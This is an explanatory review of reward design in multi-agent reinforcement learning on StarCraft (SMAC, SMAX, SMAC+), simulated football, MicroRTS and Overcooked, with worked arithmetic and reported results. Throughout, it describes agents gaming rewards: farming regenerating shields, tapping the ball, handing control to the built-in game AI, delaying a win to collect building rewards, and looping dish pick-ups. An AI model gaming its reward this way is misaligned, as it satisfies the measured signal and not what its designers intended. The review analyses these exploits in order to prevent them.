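The entry for the built-in AI under the damage reward is an inference. SMAC calculates damage from the drop in the enemies' health and shields, so damage should count no matter who dealt it. If so, leaving out the damage reward did not create the loophole, but it may have made the loophole more attractive. With the damage reward, an agent early in training earns something for each hit, which gives it a reason to stay and shoot.

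The StarCraft evidence isn't enough to tell whether sparse rewards lead to fewer exploits overall. It consists of one recollection about each kind of reward. Researchers have also trained far more StarCraft agents on the damage reward, so its flaws have had more chances to show up.

### What agents fail to learn without the damage reward

The drawbacks of the sparse reward are much better documented. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three SMAC maps with the default reward and again with the sparse one. They ran each method five times and measured its success over the last 100 test battles of each run. The methods included QMIX, QMIX with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and their own method, CMAE.

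Agents usually explore by independently taking occasional random actions. CMAE instead has all agents pursue a shared goal, a situation they have rarely seen. A StarCraft battle has too many possible states to count how often each occurs, so CMAE considers only a few variables at a time, such as the position or health of a single unit. It trains one set of policies to reach these goals and a second set to win battles. The second set learns from the experience that the first collects, but not from the bonus for reaching goals. If the exploring agents exploit their bonus, they waste training time, but the agents that researchers finally test get no reward for doing the same.

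| Map | QMIX, dense reward | QMIX, sparse reward | QMIX with bonus, sparse reward | CMAE, sparse reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3m (3 Marines against 3 Marines) | 97.9% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| 2m_vs_1z (2 Marines against 1 Zealot) | 97.1% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 44.3% |
| 3s_vs_5z (3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots) | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Samvelyan and colleagues call 3m the easiest map and recommend it for finding bugs in new code. With the sparse reward, QMIX won none of its 500 final test battles there. CMAE did far better, but its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points on 3m. Its success rate fell to 25.4 per cent when Liu and colleagues used one set of policies for both exploration and the task itself, and to 9.4 per cent when the agents explored the full state instead of a few state variables at a time.

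The Zealots on the other two maps have shields, so agents there can farm the damage reward. On 3s_vs_5z, where long chases and few kills gave some reason to suspect farming, agents trained on the damage reward still won three-quarters of their battles, while agents rewarded only for winning won none. Liu and colleagues explain that the team has to scatter the Zealots around the map and deal with them one by one, and that no method they tried could discover this without intermediate rewards. Removing the damage reward to prevent farming would have reduced wins far more than farming seems to have done.

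These results are five years old, and later methods explore better. In *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a large language model to name the important intermediate states of a task and write a short function to recognise each one. On SMAC tasks that reward only the result, they report that their method matched or surpassed QMIX with a dense reward. However, their agents also received an extra reward for each step that brought them closer to the next important state, so the language model had in effect supplied a new dense reward. The extra reward is the distance to the target before the step minus the distance after it, so an agent gains nothing by retreating and approaching again, which protects against simple farming. This doesn't help if the language model picks a state that has little to do with winning, though Qu and colleagues report that performance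 stayed strong when they deliberately added distracting states.

The same difficulty arises outside games. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that language models usually receive their reward only at the end of an answer, which can weaken the learning signal, and that researchers add intermediate rewards in response.

### Three rewards on SMAX

A more recent comparison uses SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC. It is written in JAX, a programming library that can run many simulations in parallel on graphics processors. SMAX doesn't run StarCraft II, so there is no built-in StarCraft AI that could take over the agents' units. The enemy is scripted to attack the nearest opponent it can see.

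Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, tested three rewards on a SMAX task with ten allied units, whose types and starting positions change from one episode to the next. All three rewards depend on who wins at the end. They differ in what they pay during the battle:

- the dense reward, which is the SMAX default, pays for damage to enemies
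- the death-triggered reward pays an equal bonus for each kill, and the bonuses for killing every enemy add up to the value of a win
- the sparse reward pays nothing until the end

The agents learned with IPPO, in which each agent improves its policy separately using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The experiments generally used ten runs of 80 million steps for each method, eight times as many steps as in SMAC's original experiments.

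The death-triggered reward is a compromise. Dead units don't come back, so agents can't collect the same bonus twice, but a team that kills four enemies before losing still scores higher than one that kills none. Against ten enemies, each kill is worth 0.1 if a win is worth 1. A team that kills nine and then loses earns 0.9, and one that kills all ten and wins earns 2. On SMAC, the equivalent would be to keep the bonuses for kills and victory and drop the reward for damage. That would remove the shield exploit, but agents would receive fewer rewards early in training.

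Osman and colleagues found that the choice of reward made a large difference, but their discussion neither ranks the three rewards nor gives win rates. They wanted to compare how much results varied between rewards with how much they varied between goals for their own method, ICPPO, which uses no reward. Its agents learn which actions tend to lead towards a described end state, such as one where the enemies' total health is zero. Across the six SMAX tasks in the study, ICPPO matched IPPO with the dense reward. Results varied far more between rewards than between goals, so Osman and colleagues conclude that goals are easier to specify than rewards.

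The choice of variants explains some of that gap, because one of the three rewards removed all information about progress during the battle, while all three goals still measured how much of the enemy army was left. Goals can also have loopholes. In one version, the goal is to have no living enemy in view, which a team could achieve by turning round and walking away. Osman and colleagues prevent this by treating every enemy an agent can't see as alive and at full health.

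The experiment also doesn't test the shield exploit. Osman and colleagues list health, but not shields, among the things SMAX agents can see, so the exploit may not exist there. Their two descriptions of the default reward differ slightly. One subtracts damage received from damage dealt, while the other mentions only damage dealt. The difference matters because a penalty for damage received gives an agent more reason to stay out of a fight.

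### Different rewards under one name

Papers on StarCraft don't all use "sparse" to mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues use SMAC's own sparse setting, which gives a reward only at the end of a battle, and Osman and colleagues tested a sparse reward with the same timing. Other researchers remove the reward for damage but keep a bonus for each kill, and call that sparse too. This is presumably why Qu and colleagues describe their tasks as "fully sparse".

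Suppose an untrained team kills at least one enemy in a third of its battles but never wins. A reward that includes kills gives it something to learn from in those battles, while a reward only for winning gives it almost nothing. A method that reaches a 50 per cent win rate when kills are rewarded may therefore be worse at exploring than one that reaches 20 per cent when only wins are. Comparing results from different papers requires checking the exact rewards used, which some papers give only in an appendix.

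The same reward formula can also be dense on one map and sparse on another. In most SMAC battles the enemy attacks immediately, so even a team that stands still soon has something to shoot at. If the enemy waited out of sight, the damage reward would be zero until the agents found the enemy.

### SMAC+, where agents have to find the enemy

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges+* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2022) introduces SMAC+, a set of scenarios built around this problem. In the offensive scenarios, agents must first find the enemy, sometimes by going around or destroying obstacles. In the defensive ones, they hold a hill from which their shots always do damage, while shots from the plain below do damage only half the time. Agents get no reward for searching, taking a detour or staying on the hill. The paper is inconsistent about what they do get rewarded for, saying in one place that only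 eliminating enemies counts and in another that harming them also does. In either case, a team that never meets the enemy never gets a reward.

They made the fighting in the three basic offensive scenarios easy on purpose, by giving the agents a much larger army and spreading the enemies out. A team that finds the enemy should therefore soon learn to win. Kim and colleagues trained each method three times for about five million steps and tested it in 32 battles. These are the win rates of the individual runs, in per cent:

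| Method | Enemy near | Enemy distant | Complicated route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMA | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| QMIX | 0, 100, 91 | 0, 100, 94 | 100, 88, 0 |
| MADDPG | 0, 75, 100 | 91, 0, 0 | 0, 75, 0 |
| DRIMA | 94, 94, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 97, 100, 97 |

Of the 18 runs of QMIX and MADDPG, another method that uses shared information during training, eight won no battles and the other ten won at least 75 per cent. Kim and colleagues explain that random actions decide whether a team comes across the enemy during training, and that its win rate jumps as soon as it does. An average would hide this split. QMIX's mean win rate with a nearby enemy was 64 per cent, but none of its three runs was close to that figure.

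The explanation fits the offensive results well, but runs can also split this way when the enemy comes to the agents. In a defensive scenario with armoured units, QMIX won every battle in one run and none in the other two. With only three runs per method, it is hard to say how much of the variation comes from the lack of a reward for searching.

DRIMA succeeded in all nine runs with the same reward. It is one of a family of methods that learn the range of possible returns instead of only the average, and Kim and colleagues credit its success to more efficient exploration. At least on these tasks, agents with a better learning method did not need an extra reward for finding the enemy.

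This stopped working once the fighting became difficult as well. Kim and colleagues added two scenarios with equally strong armies and a complicated route. With the enemy spread out, DRIMA won at least 94 per cent of its battles in each of three runs. In a second set of runs, which collected experience from several battles in parallel, it won 100, 80 and 0 per cent. With the enemy gathered together, so that all its units could fire at once, DRIMA won at most 16 per cent of its battles in any run of the first set and none in the second.

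Rewarding agents for finding the enemy might help here, although Kim and colleagues did not try it. But if every new sighting earned a point, a scout could collect points repeatedly by stepping in and out of view of the same enemy.

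## Football: rewards for touching the ball and moving it forward

A small reward for touching the ball is meant to teach a team to get the ball so that it can score. In a well-known story, simulated soccer players given this reward learned instead to stay beside the ball and touch it over and over. In *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, Parr (2024) describes an agent that "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score, because the touches earn more total reward than a goal.

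### When tapping the ball beats scoring

Suppose that a goal pays 1 and ends the episode, and that each touch pays c. A player with the ball can attack now, which is worth V, or tap the ball for one step and attack afterwards, which is worth c + γV. Tapping pays when

c > (1 − γ) V

With γ = 0.99, delaying an attack by one step reduces its discounted value by 1%. If the reward for touching the ball is more than a hundredth of the attack's value, the agent does better to touch the ball first and attack later. The same is true at the next step, so the agent has an incentive to keep delaying the attack.

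Now give the player 200 steps, and let an attack take 50 steps and always succeed, with a touch at every fifth step on the way. The discounted returns are:

| Behaviour | Touch pays 0.01 | Touch pays 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack at once and score | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Tap the ball for 200 steps | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Tap for 150 steps, then attack and score | 0.93 | 0.53 |

With a reward of 0.01 per touch, the best policy still scores a goal, but only just before time runs out. It earns 0.06 more than only tapping the ball, which is a weak incentive to learn how to get past a defence.

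Halving the reward for a touch makes an immediate attack the best choice only for a player who can already score. For a beginner whose attacks succeed one time in ten, V is about 0.10, so tapping the ball is the better choice if a touch is worth more than 0.001. As with the StarCraft shields, collecting small rewards most benefits agents that aren't yet good enough to win.

### Where the story comes from

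Accounts of the story usually cite Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper on reward shaping, which credits it to David Andre and Astro Teller. The paper is mainly theoretical. It proves when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and it uses the footballers as a cautionary example. Any experiment would have been Andre and Teller's.

In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) describe a team of eleven players for the simulator league of RoboCup, an international robot football competition. They used genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, scores each one, and makes new programs by altering and recombining the better ones. The score, called fitness, corresponds to the return in reinforcement learning, but lower is better.

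Because goals alone come too rarely to learn from, they also gave credit for getting near the ball and kicking it. However, they scaled these terms so that each kind of success would outweigh all the lesser kinds together:

| What the player or team does | Largest improvement in fitness |
| --- | --- |
| Gets near the ball | 0.001 |
| Kicks the ball | 0.01 |
| Keeps the ball near the opponents' goal | 0.1 |
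| Turns and runs at least once | 1 |
| Scores | 1 per goal, up to 10 |
| Wins instead of losing | 30 |

A player that spent the whole game kicking the ball would improve its fitness by at most a hundredth of a goal. The kicking score also has a limit, after which further kicks don't count. A kick counts in the player's favour only if the ball then rolls out of kicking range, so tapping it on the spot doesn't help.

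Every team also had to pass a series of trials. It first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds, then against players who stood still and kicked the ball away, and then against the 1997 RoboCup champions. A team that failed a trial got the worst possible fitness for the games it missed. A team that only tapped the ball would not have got past the empty field.

Andre and Teller don't report any players staying beside the ball. Their rule about the ball rolling away is what one would add after seeing players tap it without moving it, so the story may come from an earlier version that they described to colleagues, though this is a guess. Parr gives no source for his account. The arithmetic shows that the behaviour is plausible, but there is no published experiment with a reward formula, a learning curve or a count of touches.

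Later football projects have found other ways to limit the reward for reaching the ball. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) gives a player a large reward the first time the ball comes within kicking distance. After that, it rewards kicks and dribbles only if they move the ball closer to the opponents' goal, and it penalises moving the ball towards the player's own goal. If the penalty for losing a metre equals the reward for gaining one, dribbling back and forth yields no net reward.

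*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relies on weights instead. In its one-against-one matches, the weights are 1,000 for a goal, 0.05 for speed towards the ball and 0.1 for forward speed. If speeds are in metres per second, a robot running forward at one metre per second needs 10,000 time steps to earn as much from forward speed as from one goal. This margin is wide, but it is narrower for a beginner that hardly ever scores, because its V is much lower.

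### The Checkpoint reward

*Google Research Football* (Kurach et al., 2019) introduced a 3D football simulation of the same name for reinforcement learning. The simulation includes full eleven-a-side matches and shorter exercises, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. Learning agents can control one player or several, and the game's scripted AI controls the others.

The basic reward, called Scoring, is +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. Checkpoint adds a reward for bringing the ball towards the opponents' goal:

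1. The designers divide the opponents' half into ten regions according to distance from the goal.
2. The first time the team has the ball in a region, it receives 0.1.
3. Each region pays only once per episode, so the ten together are worth at most 1.0, the same as one goal.
4. When the team scores, it receives 1 for the goal plus 0.1 for every region it has not yet collected.

Without the last step, the reward would penalise a team for scoring from a distance. Take one team that wins the ball in the outermost region and shoots from there, and another that dribbles through all ten regions before it shoots:

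| Episode | Before the shot | If the shot goes in | Total with a goal | Total without a goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct long shot | 0.1 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Slow dribble | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A team that shoots from distance and a team that dribbles forward both earn 2.0 if they score, but discounting favours whichever team receives its reward sooner. With γ = 0.99, a long shot that goes in at step 20 has a discounted return of 1.65, while a dribble that collects a region's reward every ten steps and ends in a goal at step 100 has a return of 1.03. If the long shot also came at step 100, after 80 steps of waiting, its return would be only 0.80, since most of its reward would arrive at the end.

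In *What are possible rewards when checkpoints are enabled?*, a thread on the environment's discussion forum, Januszewski (2020) logged the reward at every step of 32 episodes of random play. The player in this exercise starts close to an empty goal, and its first forward move typically earned a reward of 0.9 in a single step, so a player who is already near the goal also collects the rewards for the more distant regions. The log also contains one reward of 1.1, which fits a goal plus the one region reward still uncollected, and four rewards of 2.0, which fit goals scored before the team had collected any region rewards.

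Januszewski was puzzled that some first moves earned no reward. Anton Raichuk, one of the environment's developers, traced this to backward passes. The environment checks who has the ball every tenth of a second, and the player was passing it away between two checks, so the possession went unrecorded. Raichuk leaned towards leaving the fault alone, because fixing it would mean making a new version of the environment, rerunning all the experiments and revising the paper. The fault does little harm to a team that goes on to score, since the team receives the missing reward when it scores.

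### If the regions paid every time

Suppose the team received 0.1 every time it brought the ball into a region, including regions it had already visited. A player could then dribble back and forth over the line between two regions. If it entered a region every five steps, it would collect 40 rewards in a 200-step episode, for a total of 4.0, twice as much as in the best episode under the real rule. Discounting with γ = 0.99 doesn't remove the incentive, because the 40 rewards are still worth 1.77, slightly more than the quick long shot. If the team instead received 0.1 for every step in possession, the player could stand still with the ball and collect 20 over 200 steps.

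Giving each reward only once per episode removes this incentive, and a designer can apply the same rule to any achievement that agents can undo and repeat. StarCraft's kill bonuses don't need this rule because agents can't undo a kill. In football, the ball keeps moving up and down the pitch, so the software has to record which rewards it has already given.

With several learners, the designer also has to decide whether the team can collect each region's reward only once or each player can collect it separately. If each player could collect it, three attackers could pass the ball around until all of them had collected the reward for every region. Together they would earn 3.0 before anyone took a shot.

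The rule makes the reward less useful in long matches. Once a team has collected the rewards for all ten regions, or has scored, its later attacks earn a reward only if they end in a goal, as under Scoring. An agent that observes only the positions of the ball and players also can't tell whether the reward for a region has already been collected, so the same position is worth more at some times than at others.

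Later papers don't always describe the Checkpoint rule the same way. *GCS* (2022), which trains teams on this environment, describes Checkpoint as an additional reward based on knowledge of football, such as a higher reward when a player owns the ball. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it may reward successful passes and defensive actions. Neither description matches Kurach and colleagues' rule. Both may only be loose summaries of the standard software, but a new reward based on them would bring back the incentive to tap the ball if it rewarded possession or passes without a limit.

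### Results with and without checkpoints

Kurach and colleagues compared the two rewards in full matches against easy, medium and hard versions of the scripted opponent. They tested PPO, IMPALA (which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once) and Ape-X DQN (a large-scale form of Q-learning). The learner controlled one footballer at a time while the scripted AI moved the teammates, so the comparison doesn't show how the rewards affect several agents learning together.

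The Checkpoint reward greatly sped up learning for PPO and IMPALA, but Ape-X DQN performed about equally well with either reward. This is probably because Ape-X DQN stores its experience and replays the most informative parts, so it can learn from one lucky goal many times, whereas PPO and IMPALA soon discard theirs. All three methods did worse as the opponent got stronger, and the hard opponent required longer training or better methods even with the additional reward.

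The results are given as goal difference, and checkpoint rewards don't count toward it. A team that learned to collect those rewards but not to score would have done no better than an untrained team. For PPO and IMPALA, at least, the reward for moving forward led to more goals, as its designers intended.

### What a team can still gain without scoring

The payment at the goal makes all scoring episodes equal, but it does nothing for attacks that fail. A missed long shot earns 0.1, while a dribble that collects every region and then loses the ball earns 1.0. If the long shot goes in with probability p and the dribble ends in a goal with probability q, their expected totals are

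long shot: 0.1 + 1.9p

dribble: 1.0 + q

A long shot that scores half the time has an expected reward of 1.05, while a dribble that scores one time in ten has an expected reward of 1.10. The agent should therefore prefer the dribble, although it produces a fifth as many goals. If the dribble's scoring rate stays the same, the long shot becomes the better choice only when it scores more than about 53% of the time.

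The checkpoint rewards cause less bias in a full match because they are worth at most one goal in total, however long the match lasts. After the team has collected them, only goals change the return. The bias is largest in short exercises with a single attack, where checkpoints make up half of the highest possible return.

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Checkpoint in an exercise of this kind. An attacker runs at a goalkeeper with five defenders chasing from behind, but the researchers moved two of the defenders in front of the attacker to make the task harder. The episode lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if the attacker scores or loses the ball. The highest possible total reward is 2.0. An average return of 1.0 could come from an attacker that scores in half its episodes and earns nothing in the others, or from one that collects the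 rewards for all ten regions every time but never scores. Researchers need to report the share of episodes with a goal to distinguish these cases.

No published multi-agent work, recent or older, seems to report a team that settled for collecting checkpoints. The lack of reports is weaker evidence against this exploit than it sounds, partly because many researchers avoid the checkpoint reward. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses only +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one because this setting is harder. Researchers who do use checkpoints have little reason to describe a failed run in which the agents kept the ball, moved it forward and didn't shoot, because it would look like ordinary slow learning.

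### Handing the ball to the built-in AI

The exploit that Kurach and colleagues document involves switching between players, not checkpoints. In football video games, a person controls one footballer at a time and can press a button to switch to another, while the game's own AI plays the rest. The environment originally gave learning agents the same switching action. Their policies used it to hand control to the built-in AI, so Kurach and colleagues removed the action.

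Like the football agents, the StarCraft agents that ran off the battlefield let the game's AI do the work. In both cases, the designers changed the environment instead of the reward. In football, the change removed a legitimate way for agents to choose which player to control.

The environment still offers an action that hands control to its scripted AI. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025), which trains full teams of eleven, leaves this action out and gives each agent 18 other actions. The paper's reward builds on the Scoring function, and a team using the scripted AI might earn that reward without learning much football.

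A goalkeeper agent in a different football simulation had another unfair advantage because it never tired. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) explains that human players have to save their energy, while the agent can exploit this difference by moving more and saving more shots. The researchers wanted the agent to move like a person, and a professional goalkeeper told them how a human would act. They then changed the reward rather than making the agent tire, adding penalties for unnecessary movement and a steady reward for staying near the middle line.

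## Strategy and cooking games: rewards for intermediate steps

Strategy and cooking games require a longer sequence of steps than football, where a team has to get the ball and move it forward to score. In a strategy game, workers must gather resources and build barracks before they have soldiers to attack with. In a cooking game, two cooks making soup must fill a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and carry the soup to the serving area. Designers therefore reward the intermediate steps, but agents can earn a lot of reward from the early steps without ever reaching the last one.

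### MicroRTS, where a soldier earns more than a win

MicroRTS (also written μRTS) is a stripped-down real-time strategy game for research. Players harvest resources, spend them on workers, buildings and combat units, and win by destroying everything the enemy owns. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, trained agents on three tasks in this game, each with a sparse and a shaped reward:

| Task | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
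| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn to attack | +1 for each valid attack order | The same, plus any reduction in the distance between the enemy base and the agent's nearest unit |
| Produce combat units | +1 for each combat unit | +7 for each combat unit, +1 for each building, +1 for harvesting resources |
| Defeat a random enemy | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | +5 for a win, +7 for each combat unit, +1 for each worker, +1 for harvesting one resource, +1 for each valid attack order, +0.2 for each building, +0.2 times the reduction in distance |

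A single policy controls every unit on its side, so each game has one learner rather than a team. The distance terms are fairly hard to exploit because retreating cancels the reward gained by advancing, as in Qu and colleagues' StarCraft method.

The other weights in the third task are more worrying, because an agent earns 7 points for each combat unit but only 5 for winning the game. With the shaped reward for the second task, agents built an average of 9.57 combat units per episode. That many would earn 67 points in the third task, more than 13 times the reward for winning. Five valid attack orders also earn as much as a win, regardless of the damage they do.

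An agent that wins quickly ends the game before it can collect all the rewards for building. Its undiscounted return is highest if it first builds everything its resources allow and only then destroys the enemy. The agent therefore has a reason to delay winning, even though limited resources cap the building rewards. StarCraft shields, by contrast, regenerate, so an agent can earn the reward for damaging them repeatedly.

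### What the agents learned from each reward

In the third task, agents trained on the shaped reward learned varied habits. Some attacked immediately with their workers, which is an efficient way to beat an opponent that acts at random, while others concentrated on harvesting and production. In a typical game that Huang and Ontañón illustrate, the agent had constructed buildings, produced workers and soldiers, and attacked enemy units, but it still hadn't won at game step 6,000. An agent trained with their method, action guidance, was about to win at step 440.

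The average match result with the shaped reward was 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, so wins outnumbered losses by only 8 percentage points against an opponent that does not try to win. Most of the remaining games were presumably draws. Agents trained on the sparse reward averaged −0.06, so they had learned nothing useful.

It is hard to tell whether the slow agents were exploiting the reward, because Huang and Ontañón's results table gives averages only for the sparse reward. The slow runs were exploits if they earned more shaped reward than the runs that attacked immediately, and local optima if they earned less. The weights make exploitation more likely, but a run that neither wins nor builds a large army would score poorly on both the sparse and shaped rewards.

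The second task is a milder case. Agents trained on the shaped reward produced 9.57 combat units per episode, while those trained on the sparse reward produced none. But the shaped-reward agents harvested all the resources before producing any combat units, and in one illustrated game they had three at step 1,410. An agent trained with a short version of action guidance harvested and produced at the same time and had three by step 890.

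Huang and Ontañón write that both kinds of agent earned similar shaped rewards. They prefer the second kind because it would have soldiers ready if the enemy attacked early, and because professional players also harvest and produce together. But neither reward measures readiness for an early attack. Both count soldiers, and only discounting gives an agent a reason to produce them sooner.

### Action guidance, step by step

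Action guidance uses the shaped reward to find good behaviour but keeps it out of the objective of the agent that researchers finally want. It involves a main agent and one or more auxiliary agents. They are not teammates. They are separate policies that take turns commanding the same units:

1. The auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward, and the main agent learns only from the sparse reward.
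2. At each step, the auxiliary agent chooses the action with probability ε, and the main agent chooses it otherwise. At first ε is 95 per cent.
3. Both agents learn from the resulting episode, but each counts only its own reward.
4. After an initial period, ε falls in a straight line, usually to zero, and the main agent then plays alone.

The auxiliary agent soon learns to build barracks and soldiers because it earns a reward at each stage. The main agent therefore encounters soldiers and its own sparse reward long before it could have produced either by itself.

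In step 3, the main agent has to learn mostly from actions that a different policy chose. The standard correction divides the main agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability under the policy that chose it, then weights the episode by the product of these ratios. If the main agent is 10 per cent less likely to choose each of 100 actions, the product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the episode hardly counts. Other episodes can get enormous weights. Huang and Ontañón avoid these extremes by treating each step separately and limiting its ratio, as PPO does. This makes learning steadier, but the correction is no longer exact.

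They tried three schedules for ε. In the short one, ε stays at 95 per cent for 800,000 steps and reaches zero a million steps later. In the long one, it stays at 95 per cent for 2 million steps and takes another 7 million to reach zero. In the third, the mixed policy, ε stops falling at 50 per cent, so the auxiliary agent continues to choose half the actions.

They also tested a rule that skips the learning update after any episode in which an agent received no reward. They suspected that the main agent was settling on a poor policy too early because so many of its episodes ended with zero reward.

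### Results and costs

These are average scores on the sparse reward over ten runs:

| Training | Attack orders | Combat units | Match result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse reward | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Shaped reward | 9.99 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Action guidance, short | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Action guidance, short, with skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.06 |
| Action guidance, long | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
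| Action guidance, long, with skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.57 |
| Mixed policy, with skipping | 10.78 | 9.36 | 0.29 |

The best match result was 0.57, compared with 0.08 for the shaped reward, but it depends on the skipping rule, which Huang and Ontañón call inconclusive. Without that rule, the long schedule scored 0.11, hardly better than the shaped reward alone. In the second task, the same rule made the long schedule worse because agents in a few runs suddenly forgot what they had learned.

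The schedule matters just as much. The short one worked well for producing soldiers, at least with skipping, but did no better than the sparse reward in full matches. A designer therefore has to tune the schedule to the task, as well as design a shaped reward and train a second policy.

Action guidance removes the shaped reward from the main agent's objective but does not fix the shaped reward itself. The auxiliary agent still earns more for a soldier than for a win, and it still chooses most of the early actions. With the long schedule, the main agent in the second task copied the auxiliary agent by harvesting everything before producing any soldiers, although its own reward did not favour that order. Huang and Ontañón suggest that more guidance makes the sparse reward easier to find but also biases how the agent earns it.

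CMAE, which Liu and colleagues tested on StarCraft, also separates exploring from winning, but its exploration policies don't depend on a designer's idea of how to win.

### Changing the weights

*Gym-μRTS*, a later report on the same simulator, describes agents trained with PPO on a revised shaped reward. A win now earns 10 points and a loss costs 10. A combat unit earns 4 points instead of 7, and the distance term is gone. The difference between winning and losing therefore equals the reward for five combat units. The opponents were much stronger, since they included the winner of the 2020 MicroRTS competition.

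The shaped reward still predicted winning poorly. In almost all the experiments, runs that differed only in their random starting point earned nearly the same shaped return, but their win-loss records could differ drastically. The report also compares two ways of giving orders, either to one unit at a time or to every square of the map at once. In a typical result, the second method earned a much higher shaped return but did about as well in matches.

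Picking the best run by its shaped return would therefore be almost the same as picking at random. *Gym-μRTS* instead picks the best of four runs by wins and losses. Its best agent won 91 per cent of its games against 13 other programs, so the shaped reward could produce a very strong player.

### Overcooked and its three bonuses

In the video game Overcooked, players share a kitchen and race to serve meals. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for two cooks. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, and an episode lasts 400 steps. A cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

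To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues added bonuses for three steps:

- placing an onion in a pot
- picking up a dish while a soup is cooking
- picking up a soup with a dish

Only the bonus for a dish has an explicit condition, and it is the bonus that most needs one. A cook can't take an onion back out of a pot, and a full pot accepts no more onions until someone removes the soup. The team can't collect the bonus for soup without cooking some. But dishes come from a dispenser that never runs out, and a cook can put a dish down on a counter and pick it up again.

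The cooks need a new dish for every soup, so the dish bonus can't be limited to once per episode like the football checkpoint rewards. Carroll and colleagues instead tied it to whether a dish was likely to be useful.

### Picking up a dish and putting it down again

Suppose each bonus is worth 3 points and the bonus for picking up a dish has no conditions. A cook facing a counter can put a dish down in one step and pick it up in the next, earning 3 points every two steps, or 600 points over a 400-step episode, without anyone cooking anything.

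Two cooks who make a soup every 40 steps deliver ten in an episode, for 200 points. Each soup also brings five bonuses (three for onions, one for the dish and one for picking up the soup), which add another 150 points in total. Their 350 points are little more than half of what one cook earns by handling the same dish over and over. Discounting doesn't fix this, because the single cook starts collecting bonuses immediately, while the first soup takes 40 steps.

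The condition changes the sums considerably:

| When picking up a dish earns 3 points | Looping for 400 steps with nothing cooking | Looping for the 20 steps a soup cooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 600 | 30 |
| Only while a soup is cooking | 0 | 30 |
| Only while a soup is cooking and no dish is on a counter | 0 | 3 |

Under Carroll and colleagues' condition, a cook that only handles dishes earns nothing unless a soup is cooking. It could still collect 30 points while each soup cooks, which is more than the 20 for delivering it. But these rewards stop when the soup is ready. To start them again, the team has to empty the pot and fill it with three more onions, so it has an incentive to keep cooking. The loop now keeps the cook only from work it could have done during the wait, such as bringing onions to a second pot.

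Also checking for dishes on counters would prevent most of the remaining exploitation. Carroll and colleagues describe the bonuses in a single sentence, so their software may well check conditions it omits. They report no agents that exploited the dish bonus in this way.

Later papers don't always mention the conditions. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for example, lists a bonus of 3 points for steps such as picking up an onion or placing it in the pot. If every pick-up earned 3 points, a cook could repeat the loop with an onion and collect 600 points without going near a pot. The description may be a loose summary of a stricter rule, but anyone who rebuilt the reward from it would make this exploit possible again.

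### Reducing the bonuses to zero

Carroll and colleagues also reduced the bonuses linearly to zero. In most kitchens, the bonuses ended after 2.5 million steps of self-play, in which the agent trained with a copy of itself as its partner. After that, only deliveries earned a reward. Designers sometimes reduce dense rewards in competitive games the same way.

Ending the bonuses before training ends guarantees that agents finish training on the intended objective. The amount of training left after the bonuses ended varied in a second set of experiments, where Carroll and colleagues trained small populations of agents together. The bonuses ended after 3 million of 8 million steps in the kitchen called Cramped Room, and after 7 million of 8 million in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone.

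But reducing the bonuses doesn't prevent a bad habit from forming early. Return to the dish bonus without its condition, and let both cooks loop, for 1,200 points between them. When the bonuses have shrunk to a fraction w of their starting value, looping beats cooking as long as

1,200w > 200 + 150w

which is true until w falls to about 0.19. On a schedule of 2.5 million steps, that happens after about 2 million. Cooking then becomes the better choice, but the agents have spent most of their training learning something else, and placing an onion now earns less than 0.6 points. They might go on to learn how to make soup, or they might find themselves with a sparse reward and no idea how to earn it. A condition on the bonus avoids this problem from the start.

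### Habits that a new partner doesn't share

Agents that earn the same reward for deliveries can still cook in incompatible ways. Researchers study this as zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner the agent has never trained with. *OvercookedV2* (2025) explains the usual test, cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately.

Carroll and colleagues had already found that self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of human play. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for a soup that never came. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with people who went the other way.

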